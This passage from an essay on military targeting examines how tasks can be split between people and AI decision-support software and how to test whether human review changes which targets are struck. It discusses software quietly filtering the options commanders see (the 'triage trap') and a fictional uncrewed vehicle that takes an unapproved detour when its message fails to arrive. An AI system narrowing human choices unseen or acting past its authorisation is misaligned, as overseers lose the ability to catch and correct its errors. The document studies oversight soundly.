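# Dividing targeting tasks between humans and machines in advance, and testing whether human review works

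## How targets are chosen, and what human control is supposed to mean

Targeting is the process by which an armed force finds, identifies, selects, approves and attacks a target, and then assesses the result. Armed forces now use software for large parts of this work. It sorts intelligence, ranks possible targets and recommends what to strike. Commanders say that people still make the decision to attack. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by the American admiral Brad Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Cooper added that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours and sometimes days, a speed that makes his promise harder to keep.

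Under one proposal for keeping human control over targeting, a force would write down which targeting tasks belong to people and which to machines before it uses a system. It would then test whether the people's checks change what gets attacked. Whether that would be enough depends on what the tasks are and what "human control" means. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have argued over the phrase since 2013.

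### From first sighting to damage report

Published doctrines divide the targeting process in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of them, including NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), into four phases: setting goals, developing targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the mission, and assessing it. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back. A finer division into seven steps is more useful for dividing tasks between humans and machines.

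A force first has to find a possible target. The case for using software is easiest to make here, because sensors and informants produce far more material than analysts can look at. Software can combine imagery, intelligence reports and even social media, and flag what looks relevant. Next, somebody has to identify the object, which means confirming that it is the tank or headquarters it appears to be. Even close allies disagree about where in the process this happens. When NATO (2016) issued an earlier edition of its doctrine, Italy recorded a reservation that placed "positive identification" in the execution phase only for dynamic targeting, the pursuit of targets that turn up outside the plan. Anyone who wants to assign identification to a person first has to settle when it takes place.

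In the next step, nomination, an analyst proposes the target for a list and argues for its priority. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that can also nominate targets. It compares a person's habits and movements with those of people already under suspicion, and proposes that person as a possible target if the patterns correlate.

The fourth step is to check whether the attack is lawful and how much it would harm civilians. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions. Planners estimate the harm and choose the weapon and time of attack accordingly. Software can add maps of critical infrastructure to the estimate, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that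 helps choose the munition. In a policy note, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, HCSS (2025), accepts that such tools can help protect civilians but warns that they may reduce the weighing of harm against advantage to a numerical calculation. Judging how many deaths would be excessive for destroying a bridge is a different kind of task from estimating how many people are in a building, which a program can do.

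A commander then approves the attack. The American manual of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) treats the commander's decision and the assignment of forces as a separate phase. Software is used before and after this step but does not formally take it over. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US Army's system automatically sends target data and fire orders to the artillery once a human gives approval. During the attack, software can track the target and update its position. Afterwards it can help assess the damage, and that assessment is used to draw up the next target list, so a mistake in it can carry over into the next round of targeting.

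The time this takes varies greatly. The American cycle for planned air strikes runs for 72 hours before the first aircraft takes off and routinely handles hundreds of targets. Developing and nominating targets takes about 24 of those hours, and matching weapons, aircraft and crews to them takes about 30, partly in parallel. Dynamic targeting compresses the work into a short chain (find, fix, track, target, engage), and only a small reserve of aircraft stands by for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would like software to shorten the 72 hours. Besides the military benefit, they argue that it would improve safety, because staffs still coordinate targets with spreadsheets and slides, and mismatched versions can get civilians or friendly troops killed. But slow planning also leaves time for someone to object, and a force that speeds it up has to decide how much of that time to keep.

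### When the person only approves

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or describes targets for a person who decides. The American Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender are the best-known examples. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support is used throughout the cycle, though only barely in setting goals.

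The distinction between them can depend on which mode a weapon is in. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) also separates decision support for processing intelligence from decision support for nominating targets, because each raises its own difficulties. That seems right, since a program that transcribes intercepted calls has little in common with one that proposes whom to kill, even though both are called decision support.

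Diplomats and lawyers have worried mostly about autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, note that decision support has received comparatively little attention. This is because an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian, while the same mistake by a decision-support system has no effect until a person believes it and acts on it.

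That extra step protects people only if the operator can use it, and operators can lose that ability even though the decision still counts as human in law and in the log file. The system chooses what the operator sees, so the operator may never learn of the evidence or the alternative target that the software left out. Fast decisions leave no time to look further, and operators also defer to the system. Blanchard and Bruun describe the end state as a de facto autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves what the system recommends.

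Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. A reviewer who approves a recommendation despite a contradicting photograph on the screen shows this bias, but a reviewer who had no way of knowing about the error does not. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct recommendation because it comes from a machine. This makes the results worse, even though the reviewer appears to be exercising independent judgment.

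### What would make control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems* that Moyes urged the UK government in 2013 to make such control over individual attacks the centre of any effort to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Roff and Moyes (2016) developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, starting from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They wrote about autonomous weapons, but the second premise applies equally to decision-support systems.

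Their conditions cover the whole arrangement around a weapon:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context.
- A human acts in time, and someone or something can still intervene in time.
- Identifiable people answer for the result.

Human control must also apply to each individual attack. A general order from headquarters is not enough, because the law requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to judge each case. Roff and Moyes concede that nobody has defined in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. They also leave open how much of each condition is sufficient, which they call a political choice.

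In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what relation between people and a system counts as control. They started from an older account of moral responsibility, which says that a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is in some sense the person's own. They derived two conditions from it, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons in the circumstances. Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Having a person sign off on each strike does not by itself satisfy either condition. Suppose a commander decides that strikes near a school must stop during lessons. If the target list does not change, tracking has failed. If the list changes but nobody in the chain understands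 how the program ranks people, or what is at stake when it ranks them wrongly, tracing has failed.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, come closest to something a staff officer could apply. A lawyer and a philosopher of science, they ask what the human is there for and find three jobs: to stop malfunctions from hitting civilians (the "fail-safe actor"), to be someone a court can hold responsible (the "accountability attractor"), and to make sure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and death (the "moral agency enactor"). Which arrangement secures all three depends, in their view, on the case. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

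1. A human picks the targets and starts every attack.
2. A program offers several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program picks the targets and a human has to approve them first.
4. A program picks and attacks targets while a human watches and can abort.
5. A program picks and attacks targets within goals set beforehand, and no human takes further part.

If-then rules set the level of human control for each situation. The "if" part describes the mission, where it takes place and how the system works, and the "then" part states the level required. Level 1 or 2 applies unless states have jointly agreed on an exception. A weapon that only shoots down incoming shells in a well-structured setting may operate at level 4. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making require more human control. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits of space and time are so tight that targeting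 decisions can still be reliably traced to a person.

Much decision support is at level 3 on this scale, below the default. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow level 3 for planned strikes, arguing that people already made the real decision at the planning stage and only need to confirm that nothing has changed. But planners now use software too. If a program nominated the target at that stage, the approval may be the first human judgement in the process, and the reason for the exception no longer applies.

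The scale also doesn't measure how well the human performs. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this and ask for training and for systems that explain their recommendations. They also observe that automation bias gets worse when the human's only role is to override a choice the machine has already made.

### The complaint that the demand is empty

Wood, in *Ethics and Information Technology*, objects that the founding texts demand meaningful human control without saying what it would look like in practice. Where they are specific, he finds that they amount to a "ban in disguise". If a human must directly control each attack, missile defences that have protected ships and bases for decades become impermissible, and so might any munition that scatters over an area. Calvert, who works on transport rather than weapons, likewise finds in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful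 Human Control* (2025) that the concept does not yet give explicit enough guidance for safety-critical systems.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" as a marker for work that the policy community still has to do, and Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" with keeping states in the conversation. Negotiators have since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is hardly more definite. Neither phrase is of much use to someone writing a procedure for a targeting cell.

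Wood argues that people can exercise control in advance by choosing the place, the hour, the sensors and the target types. He sees a weapon that then runs unsupervised within those limits as an extension of their will. For example, a responsible commander would keep an anti-tank weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers away from construction sites and farmland. The Dutch government had earlier taken a similar position, that humans exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that conditions change after launch, especially with weapons such as Israel's Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars. They also cite the British Brimstone missile, whose original version searched for targets by itself. That version was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the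 target by laser.

Wood is harsher on decision-support systems than most critics of autonomous weapons are. He calls these systems the archetype of "will-offloading" because the machine's answer comes first and frames everything the human thinks afterwards, and a human who defers to it has stopped acting as a moral agent. He rejects the argument that setting the parameters of a recommendation system is the same as setting the limits of an autonomous weapon, because the officer using the weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand.

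That reversal of the usual ranking is worth taking seriously, but it depends on how reviewers behave in practice. Wood himself allows that design and training affect how far people defer to the machine. His charge holds if reviewers rarely catch the machine's mistakes, but it is much weaker if they often do. His notion of control also won't satisfy people who want control in order to protect civilians, because he holds that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and merely uses it criminally.

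### The proposal and its question

A task division is a written assignment, made before use, of each targeting task to a human, a machine or both. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are similar, but they assign a level of control to a whole weapon rather than assigning each task. Human review is a person's check of a recommendation before anyone acts on it. An effectiveness test examines whether that review changes outcomes, and whether it improves them. Existing advice stops short of recommending such a test. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends qualification exams for operators in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. An exam can show that an operator knows the system, but not whether the operator's review changes which buildings are hit.

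A force that passed both parts may still lack meaningful human control. The division of tasks could specify who answers for each step, which helps with tracing and accountability, and the test bears directly on the fail-safe role. Neither obviously fulfils the third role Amoroso and Tamburrini give to human control, the moral one. For example, a second program that checked the first might catch more errors than any person and easily pass a test based on outcomes. People who want human control only to reduce mistaken attacks should welcome that program, but those who think a human being must make the decision to kill another will object that it removes human control.

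Testing human review is also difficult in practice. The test has to distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve everything without checking, and the two leave almost identical records when the system is nearly always right.

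## Theory: how tasks can be divided in advance

A test of human review needs a standard for the reviewer's work. If a written division of tasks makes an analyst responsible for confirming that a building is a headquarters, observers can check whether the analyst does so. They can't check a requirement as vague as keeping an officer "in the loop". Since 1951, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have divided tasks by asking whether people or machines perform each one better. Some military researchers instead ask which decisions a person ought to make, and for some targeting tasks this leads to a different answer.

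### Who is better at what

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of air traffic control. One chapter compared people with machines in eleven statements. People were better at recognising patterns, improvising, exercising judgement and reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule. Machines were better at fast responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and they thought that cost, training and the upkeep of skills also mattered in dividing tasks. Without these cautions, the list implies that designers should automate whatever a machine does better and leave the rest to people.

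For targeting, the list gives a sensible first answer. Software should search the imagery, and people should judge what an odd pattern of traffic means. But the list assigns each function entirely to people or to software. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead let the designer choose a level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

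The scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the person works without computer assistance. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person agrees. At level 6 the person has only a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person.

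Describing a targeting system this way shows differences that a single label hides. Two systems might both wait for a commander's approval, which puts them both at level 3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale. One gives the staff the drone video and intercepted calls behind a recommendation, while the other gives them only an address and a confidence score. The second system has automated far more of the analysis, and its commander has much less evidence for deciding whether to approve a recommendation.

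Parasuraman and colleagues choose among levels of automation by looking first at how each affects the person's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. That order suits targeting, where the person is supposed to be the safeguard, but applying it takes data. Jamieson and Skraaning note that almost 35 years after the Fitts report, a reviewer still found such methods weak in application, partly because they presumed measurements of human performance. They also report a frustrating gap between what models based on levels of automation predict and what happens in practice. A force that leaves identification to people because they do it better must have tested both people and software on the same images.

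Choosing how to divide tasks also involves more than performance. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) follows a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues in treating allocation as a search through trade-offs between possible divisions. Those trade-offs include ethics and cooperation as well as who does what.

### Moral decisions for people

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose that people make every moral decision. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical safety, privacy or freedom. Deciding to do nothing or to hand the matter to somebody else counts too. Machines may do all other work, including carrying out a moral decision that a person has already made.

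The proposal requires that people have enough time and information to do the tasks assigned to them. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a person without these to the driver of a self-driving car that abruptly returns the steering in difficult traffic. The driver was never in control but will get the blame. They use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs responsibility for a fault in the design. If a commander must approve a target, the commander must therefore have the time and evidence to assess it. Planners can check this before the system goes into use by comparing the time a task needs with the time the operation allows.

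It is harder to say whether a machine is making a decision or carrying one out. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew chose makes no decision. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship follows a less precise order. An unmanned vessel that neutralises whatever it classifies as a threat has considerable room for interpretation. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave it to experts to judge how much room is acceptable. A program that ranks buildings by "military value" seems close to the unmanned vessel, because somebody has to turn that phrase into numbers and the program applies them to cases nobody has considered.

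Their summary contains a stricter rule, which excludes any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read literally, this would ban target ranking, because a ranking is meant to influence the decision. But they also approve of software that helps a person with risk prediction and estimates of collateral damage, with explanations to keep the person from trusting it too much or too little. These positions are hard to reconcile. The rule allows decision-support systems only if it is read more loosely, to mean that a machine may influence a decision if the person can see how it does so and can resist it.

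### Why the division should move, and what that costs

Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters, or withdraw. A single new fact, such as a child at a window, changes which of these is defensible and can turn a technical task into a moral one. The group therefore wants tasks to pass between people and machines as circumstances change.

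They describe the options as reusable patterns of teamwork. In one, a drone surveys an area at low altitude by itself until its operator notices civilians. The operator then takes over and weighs a thorough search against the civilians' privacy. In another, a person forbids low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone follows that rule. Someone who decides early has more time to think but poorer information than someone who decides at the last moment. The group usually advises making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping a way to correct them late in the task.

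Reassigning tasks during a mission in this way makes it harder to fix the division in writing. An operator or a program has to notice when the situation has become a moral one. If an operator must watch for that moment, the machine has saved little work, and if a program watches, it is making a sensitive classification itself. The person who takes over must be free to do so and must know what is going on. Investigators will later want to know who or what held the task at a given moment. Good test results for one arrangement also prove little about the arrangement that replaces it during the mission.

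The best compromise is probably for the division to specify in advance when tasks will move between humans and machines. For example, identification might return to a person whenever civilians appear, with at least ten minutes for that person to do it, and the attack would stop if nobody was available. Staff and testers then know all the possible assignments in advance, although this works only for changes that somebody foresaw.

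Moving tasks back to people also adds to their work. Eight soldiers tried out an early version of the TNO group's ideas in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill beside a simulated, unarmed robot dog after an explosion in a fictional town. Several of them considered human control important but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight. In response, the designers added a requirement to limit communication and suggested settling more questions beforehand. Eight soldiers' impressions of a simulated rescue are weak evidence about targeting, but someone reviewing a list of two hundred buildings would have more reason to object to the number of approvals.

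The group proposes evaluating a design by whether people felt in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide, and whether the team's behaviour seemed ethically right to them afterwards. These measures do not include how many wrong targets were approved.

### Orders written before the operation

Sometimes people can control a machine only in advance. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a British paper for NATO, Boardman and McNeish give four reasons: an enemy jams the communications link, events move too fast, there are more machines than people to watch them, or the information is too complex to follow. Some air defence guns already work this way, firing by themselves within limits set by their crews.

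In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive for such cases. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The military directive would describe the system and the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also specify who is accountable for what, the procedures for safety and for recovering damaged equipment, and the records to keep for later review.

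The preparation matters more than the form. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, wants the commander to work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and experienced operators. In the simulation, they would slow down fast systems, such as automatic cyber defences, until a person can judge each step, and speed up slow ones, such as undersea patrols, so that everyone stays awake. During the operation, the system compares what its sensors pick up with the scenarios in the directive, responds as the commander authorised, and keeps a log. As with a patient's consent, the commander's signature counts as authorisation only if the commander knew enough when signing and nobody had selected the facts to serve an agenda.

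Medicine also provides the strongest evidence against the idea. Devitt cites extensive evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and the conversations rarely go deep enough to cover them. Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind. This is convincing for one of Devitt's examples, a robot that looks for trapped miners, but less so for an attack on an apartment building whose occupants come and go. The analogy is also weak because patients sign directives about their own bodies, whereas the people who live near a target have not agreed to anything.

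Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's term for a looser arrangement. They build on mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to proceed. They argue that constant supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. They therefore propose that the commander also state an intent to the machine and let it choose the means.

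They illustrate this with a fictional evacuation. A commander under fire sends a badly wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The commander picks the second of three routes, puts concealment before speed, and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends its message, which fails to arrive, and takes the detour anyway. The commander gets the notice partway through the detour and approves.

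Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success because it shows the initiative expected of a good human subordinate. For an evacuation they may be right, since waiting for radio contact could have killed the soldier. In an attack, the same behaviour would remove the human check whenever the radio link failed, and an enemy can make it fail. Waiting during an attack often lets the target escape, and sometimes the target goes on to do harm, but it avoids killing people in a mistaken bombing.

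Hepworth and colleagues extend their concept to all military AI and place accountability more with the unit and its system of controls than with one person who can override the machine. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for an identifiable person who understands the attack. A directive in Devitt's sense at least lists what the machine may do, whereas a statement of intent leaves the machine to interpret what isn't specified. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the machine's actions may then not be predictable in every circumstance.

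### One building, seven tasks

For decision support, where a person is present throughout, the division can be much more specific than in either document. Suppose a program flags a furniture workshop on the edge of a town as a probable assembly site for drones. Vans arrive there at night, and phones linked to a militia have been active inside. The bakery next door has a queue every morning. The case and the times below are fictional, and a real force would have to establish its own times by trial.

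| Task | Who does it | What the person must see | Minimum time | If that time is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the building | Machine, within an area and target types that an analyst sets | The search settings and the places the sensors do not cover | 30 minutes a day for all searches together | The program keeps to the last settings an analyst approved |
| Identify it | Human | Dated images and intercepts, including those that suggest an ordinary workshop | 20 minutes | The building stays unconfirmed and nobody may nominate it |
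| Nominate and rank it | Both: the program proposes a rank, an analyst argues the case | The reasons for the rank, and similar sites that the program placed lower or dropped | 10 minutes | The building waits for the next list |
| Check the law and civilian harm | Both: the program estimates harm, a legal adviser judges whether it is excessive | Who is there at which hours, the age of the data, the range of the estimate | 30 minutes | No strike |
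| Approve the attack | Human commander | The case for and against, other ways to the same result, political consequences | 10 minutes | No strike; silence does not count as approval |
| Attack | Both: the machine guides the weapon, a human watches and can abort | A live picture of the workshop and the street | 2 minutes before release | The aircraft keeps its weapon |
| Assess the result | Both: the program compares images, an analyst outside the approving team judges | Images from before and after, and reports of casualties | 60 minutes | The result counts as unknown and does not feed the next list |

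The columns reflect conditions for human control that Boardman and McNeish take from earlier NATO work. These include enough time, an understanding of both the situation and the system, a real choice between courses of action, and the power to change what the system does. An analyst who sees only a score does not meet them. Devitt gives the example of a classifier that labels an object an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. The figure measures how well the image fits the model, so the object may still be a cardboard cut-out made to fool the classifier. The analyst who identifies the workshop therefore has to see the evidence that it makes furniture.

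Adding up the minimum times shows how much staff time a division of tasks requires from a headquarters. Apart from the shared search settings, the workshop takes 72 minutes of human attention before the weapon leaves the aircraft. A hundred such buildings a day would take 120 hours, or fifteen people working eight-hour shifts on nothing else. Assessing the results would take another hundred hours. A commander with four people for this work can therefore tell before the first strike that they can't carry out the human tasks for a hundred strikes a day.

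A division will come under most pressure in the last column. Under the TNO group's rule, once time has run out, a moral task cannot stay with a person in name only, and it cannot pass to the machine either. The remaining options are to wait, find more staff or call off the strike. If the workshop does build drones, waiting may lead to deaths. Commanders will therefore want exceptions, some for good reasons. A written default at least requires somebody to ask for the exception and sign it.

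### Options that nobody sees

Even when a person approves every strike, the software chooses which options that person sees. Summers (October 2026), writing in the defence journal War on the Rocks, calls this danger the "triage trap". Suppose a program screens 2,000 buildings and passes on 50, of which the commander rejects ten. No one has looked at the other 1,950, although the 20 per cent rejection rate looks like vigorous review.

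Omissions from the list can cause harm because commanders choose between targets. If two bridges carry the same supplies and the program drops the one without houses around it, the commander may carefully and lawfully weigh harm against advantage and still approve the wrong bridge in good faith, because nobody compared the two.

Dividing the tasks in advance can reduce this problem. Under the division in the table, analysts must see similar sites that the program ranked lower, and a force could also have them examine a random sample of everything the program discarded. Both measures take time, and Summers concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. Neither measure helps with a building that the sensors never covered, so a person also needs to be responsible for the search settings.

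### When jobs and machines change

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject dividing tasks between humans and machines in this way. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's. They argue that such lists assume a machine can take over one task without changing the others, whereas automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. The workshop illustrates this problem. Analysts who used to search the imagery themselves learned what a normal street looks like at night. Once a program does the searching, they lose that practice, and the identification that the table leaves to them gets harder, although its row has not changed.

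Dekker and Woods prefer to ask how to make people and machines "get along together". That question is useful to a designer, but answering it does not settle whether software may nominate a building as a target, which a force must decide. Parasuraman and colleagues had already acknowledged that automation changes human activity and can impose new demands for coordination, and they still assigned levels of automation. Dekker and Woods's objection gives a force more reason to distrust a division of tasks than to avoid writing one. After reassigning any task, the force should retest the whole chain, including the tasks that supposedly stayed the same.

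Lists of what humans and machines do better also go out of date. Fitts and his co-authors noted that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but programs that learn from examples now routinely do a version of this. How much such a change matters depends on why a person was given the task. In the table, a human identifies the workshop because humans are assumed to do it better, and a good enough trial could overturn that assumption. The commander's approval, however, rests on the moral case for human control, which better software does not refute. Those who divide the tasks should therefore record the reason for each assignment, so that later staff can tell which ones are open to revision.

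Summers makes a related distinction from British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law and a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. In Summers's example, an enemy commander is in a compound near a site of great cultural significance. Intelligence has confirmed his identity and the expected harm is within legal limits, but he is also in contact with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave. In Summers's view, no algorithm resolves the choice of whether to strike. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements stay human, before they fully integrate these systems. The limits could move as AI improves, but at different rates for different kinds of judgement.

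An early agreement would help because defaults are easier to defend before a war than during one. It would not give people more time to make the judgements it reserves for them. Summers puts the pace of the recent war with Iran at about 86 seconds per targeting decision, and does not think present review procedures can survive. The article proposes using AI for the review as well. Programs could bring up precedents and warn of trouble with allies, and a "live red team" could challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Governments would almost certainly have to trust the technology more than they do now.

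The red team, a second program that searches for contrary evidence, is the most promising part of the proposal because software can do this search quickly. In the workshop case, it might find a furniture shop's delivery records, leaving the analyst's twenty minutes for judging them. But it could miss the same things as the program it checks, for example if both draw on the same intercepts. A reviewer who sees that it found no contrary evidence may then look less closely than before. It also does nothing about the triage trap unless its designers have it present the case for the targets that the first program dropped as well. Summers reports no trial of the idea. A first trial could give the same nominations, some of them deliberately wrong, to reviewers with and without the second program.

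## Theory: how to measure whether human review changes outcomes

A rejection rate of one in ten doesn't show that a headquarters has its software under control, because the reviewers may have rejected good targets instead of mistakes. The arithmetic for checking this is simple, but it requires knowing what the targets really were, which is much harder to find out.

### Why the override rate proves nothing

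Suppose a program makes *N* recommendations and a share *p* of them are wrong. The detection rate *d* is the share of the wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and the false rejection rate *f* is the share of the correct ones that they reject. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that they reject, is then

override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

and the number of wrong recommendations that get past them is

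errors that pass = *Np*(1 − *d*).

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 60 of the wrong ones, so *d* is 0.6, and 45 of the 900 correct ones, so *f* is 0.05. Their override rate is 10.5 per cent, and 40 errors pass. If they instead rejected 10.5 per cent of the recommendations at random, the override rate would be the same, but about 90 errors would pass.

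| | No review | Reviewers who read the files | Random rejection (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 | 60 | 10.5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 45 | 94.5 |
| Override rate | 0% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 100 | 40 | 89.5 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 10% | 4.5% | 10% |

Random rejection prevents a few mistaken attacks only because it prevents attacks in general. The approved list has the same share of wrong targets as the list the program produced. Reviewers would also have an override rate of 10.5 per cent if they rejected all 100 wrong targets and five correct ones, or if they rejected 105 correct targets and no wrong ones.

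A low override rate also proves little about whether human review works. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the program's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. If the program was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, officers who rejected every wrong recommendation and no others would have produced that figure, but so would officers who rejected one recommendation in twenty at random.

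The useful comparison is between *d* and *f*. If the two are equal, reviewers reject wrong recommendations no more often than correct ones. Something close to this happened when the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments, summarised by the EDPS, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received advice from a program built to reduce bias and others from one without that correction, and they were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair. They tended to put their company's interests first rather than decide at random, so equal rates can also come from people who carefully apply the wrong standard.

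Airport security researchers use the same measures. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* lists four outcomes for a screener, who can flag or clear a bag that does or doesn't contain a prohibited item. The terms come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they flag something. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to the oversight of AI, where a person gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. A commander who orders reviewers to reject whenever they are in doubt will raise both *d* and *f* without making them any better at telling a drone factory from a furniture workshop, so a force that reports only its detection rate can improve that figure just by giving this order.

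### When rejection makes things better

A review can change what a force attacks and still do more harm than good. Let *W* stand for the harm of attacking a wrong target and *C* for the cost of leaving a correct one alone. Review improves the result, leaving aside the time it takes, if

*pdW* > (1 − *p*)*fC*.

In the example, 60*W* has to exceed 45*C*, so a mistaken attack has to count more than three quarters as much as a lost military target. If engineers improve the program until only 1 per cent of its recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers keep the same two rates, the reviewers will reject 6 wrong targets and about 50 correct ones in 1,000 cases. A mistaken attack then has to count more than eight times as much as a lost target. Many people would accept that ratio if the mistake kills a family and the lost target is a truck. It is less clear that they would if the lost target is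 a missile launcher about to fire on a city. Somebody has to decide on the ratio before anyone can call the review a success.

Reviewers also differ in what they can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish three arrangements, using a route planner as an example. Under "trivial monitoring" the program offers a driver one route to accept or refuse. Under "endpoint action" it offers several and the driver picks one. In an "involved interaction" the driver and the program plan the journey together, including the departure time and the number of stops. A reviewer under trivial monitoring can only shorten a target list. A reviewer who can replace a bridge beside houses with one in open country may prevent more harm, but *d* and *f* don't capture this, so a tester also has to score the replacement.

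Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety. They also warn that outsiders cannot easily tell which arrangement a system has, since a program may collect a person's answers and ignore them. A tester could enter different answers and check whether the target list changes. The tester should also keep tracking each rejected target, because a building that a reviewer rejects on Monday may reappear on Tuesday's list and be approved.

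### Four ways to run the test

**Before and after the advice.** A tester can ask reviewers to judge a target from the file, show them the program's recommendation and then ask again. A study at West Point, the American military academy, used this design. Suppose reviewers recognise 80 of the 100 wrong targets without advice, but reject only 60 after seeing the recommendations. The advice has reduced the number of correct judgements by 20, which a tester who measured only the final detection rate would miss.

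Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the recommendation can change the decision they make afterwards. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve how they work with an algorithm. The test may therefore overstate how well review works in a force whose reviewers normally see the recommendation first. The force could make the early judgement part of its normal procedure, but this would add minutes to the review of every target. Even then, the judgement would not be fully independent, since the reviewer sees the building only because a program put it on the screen.

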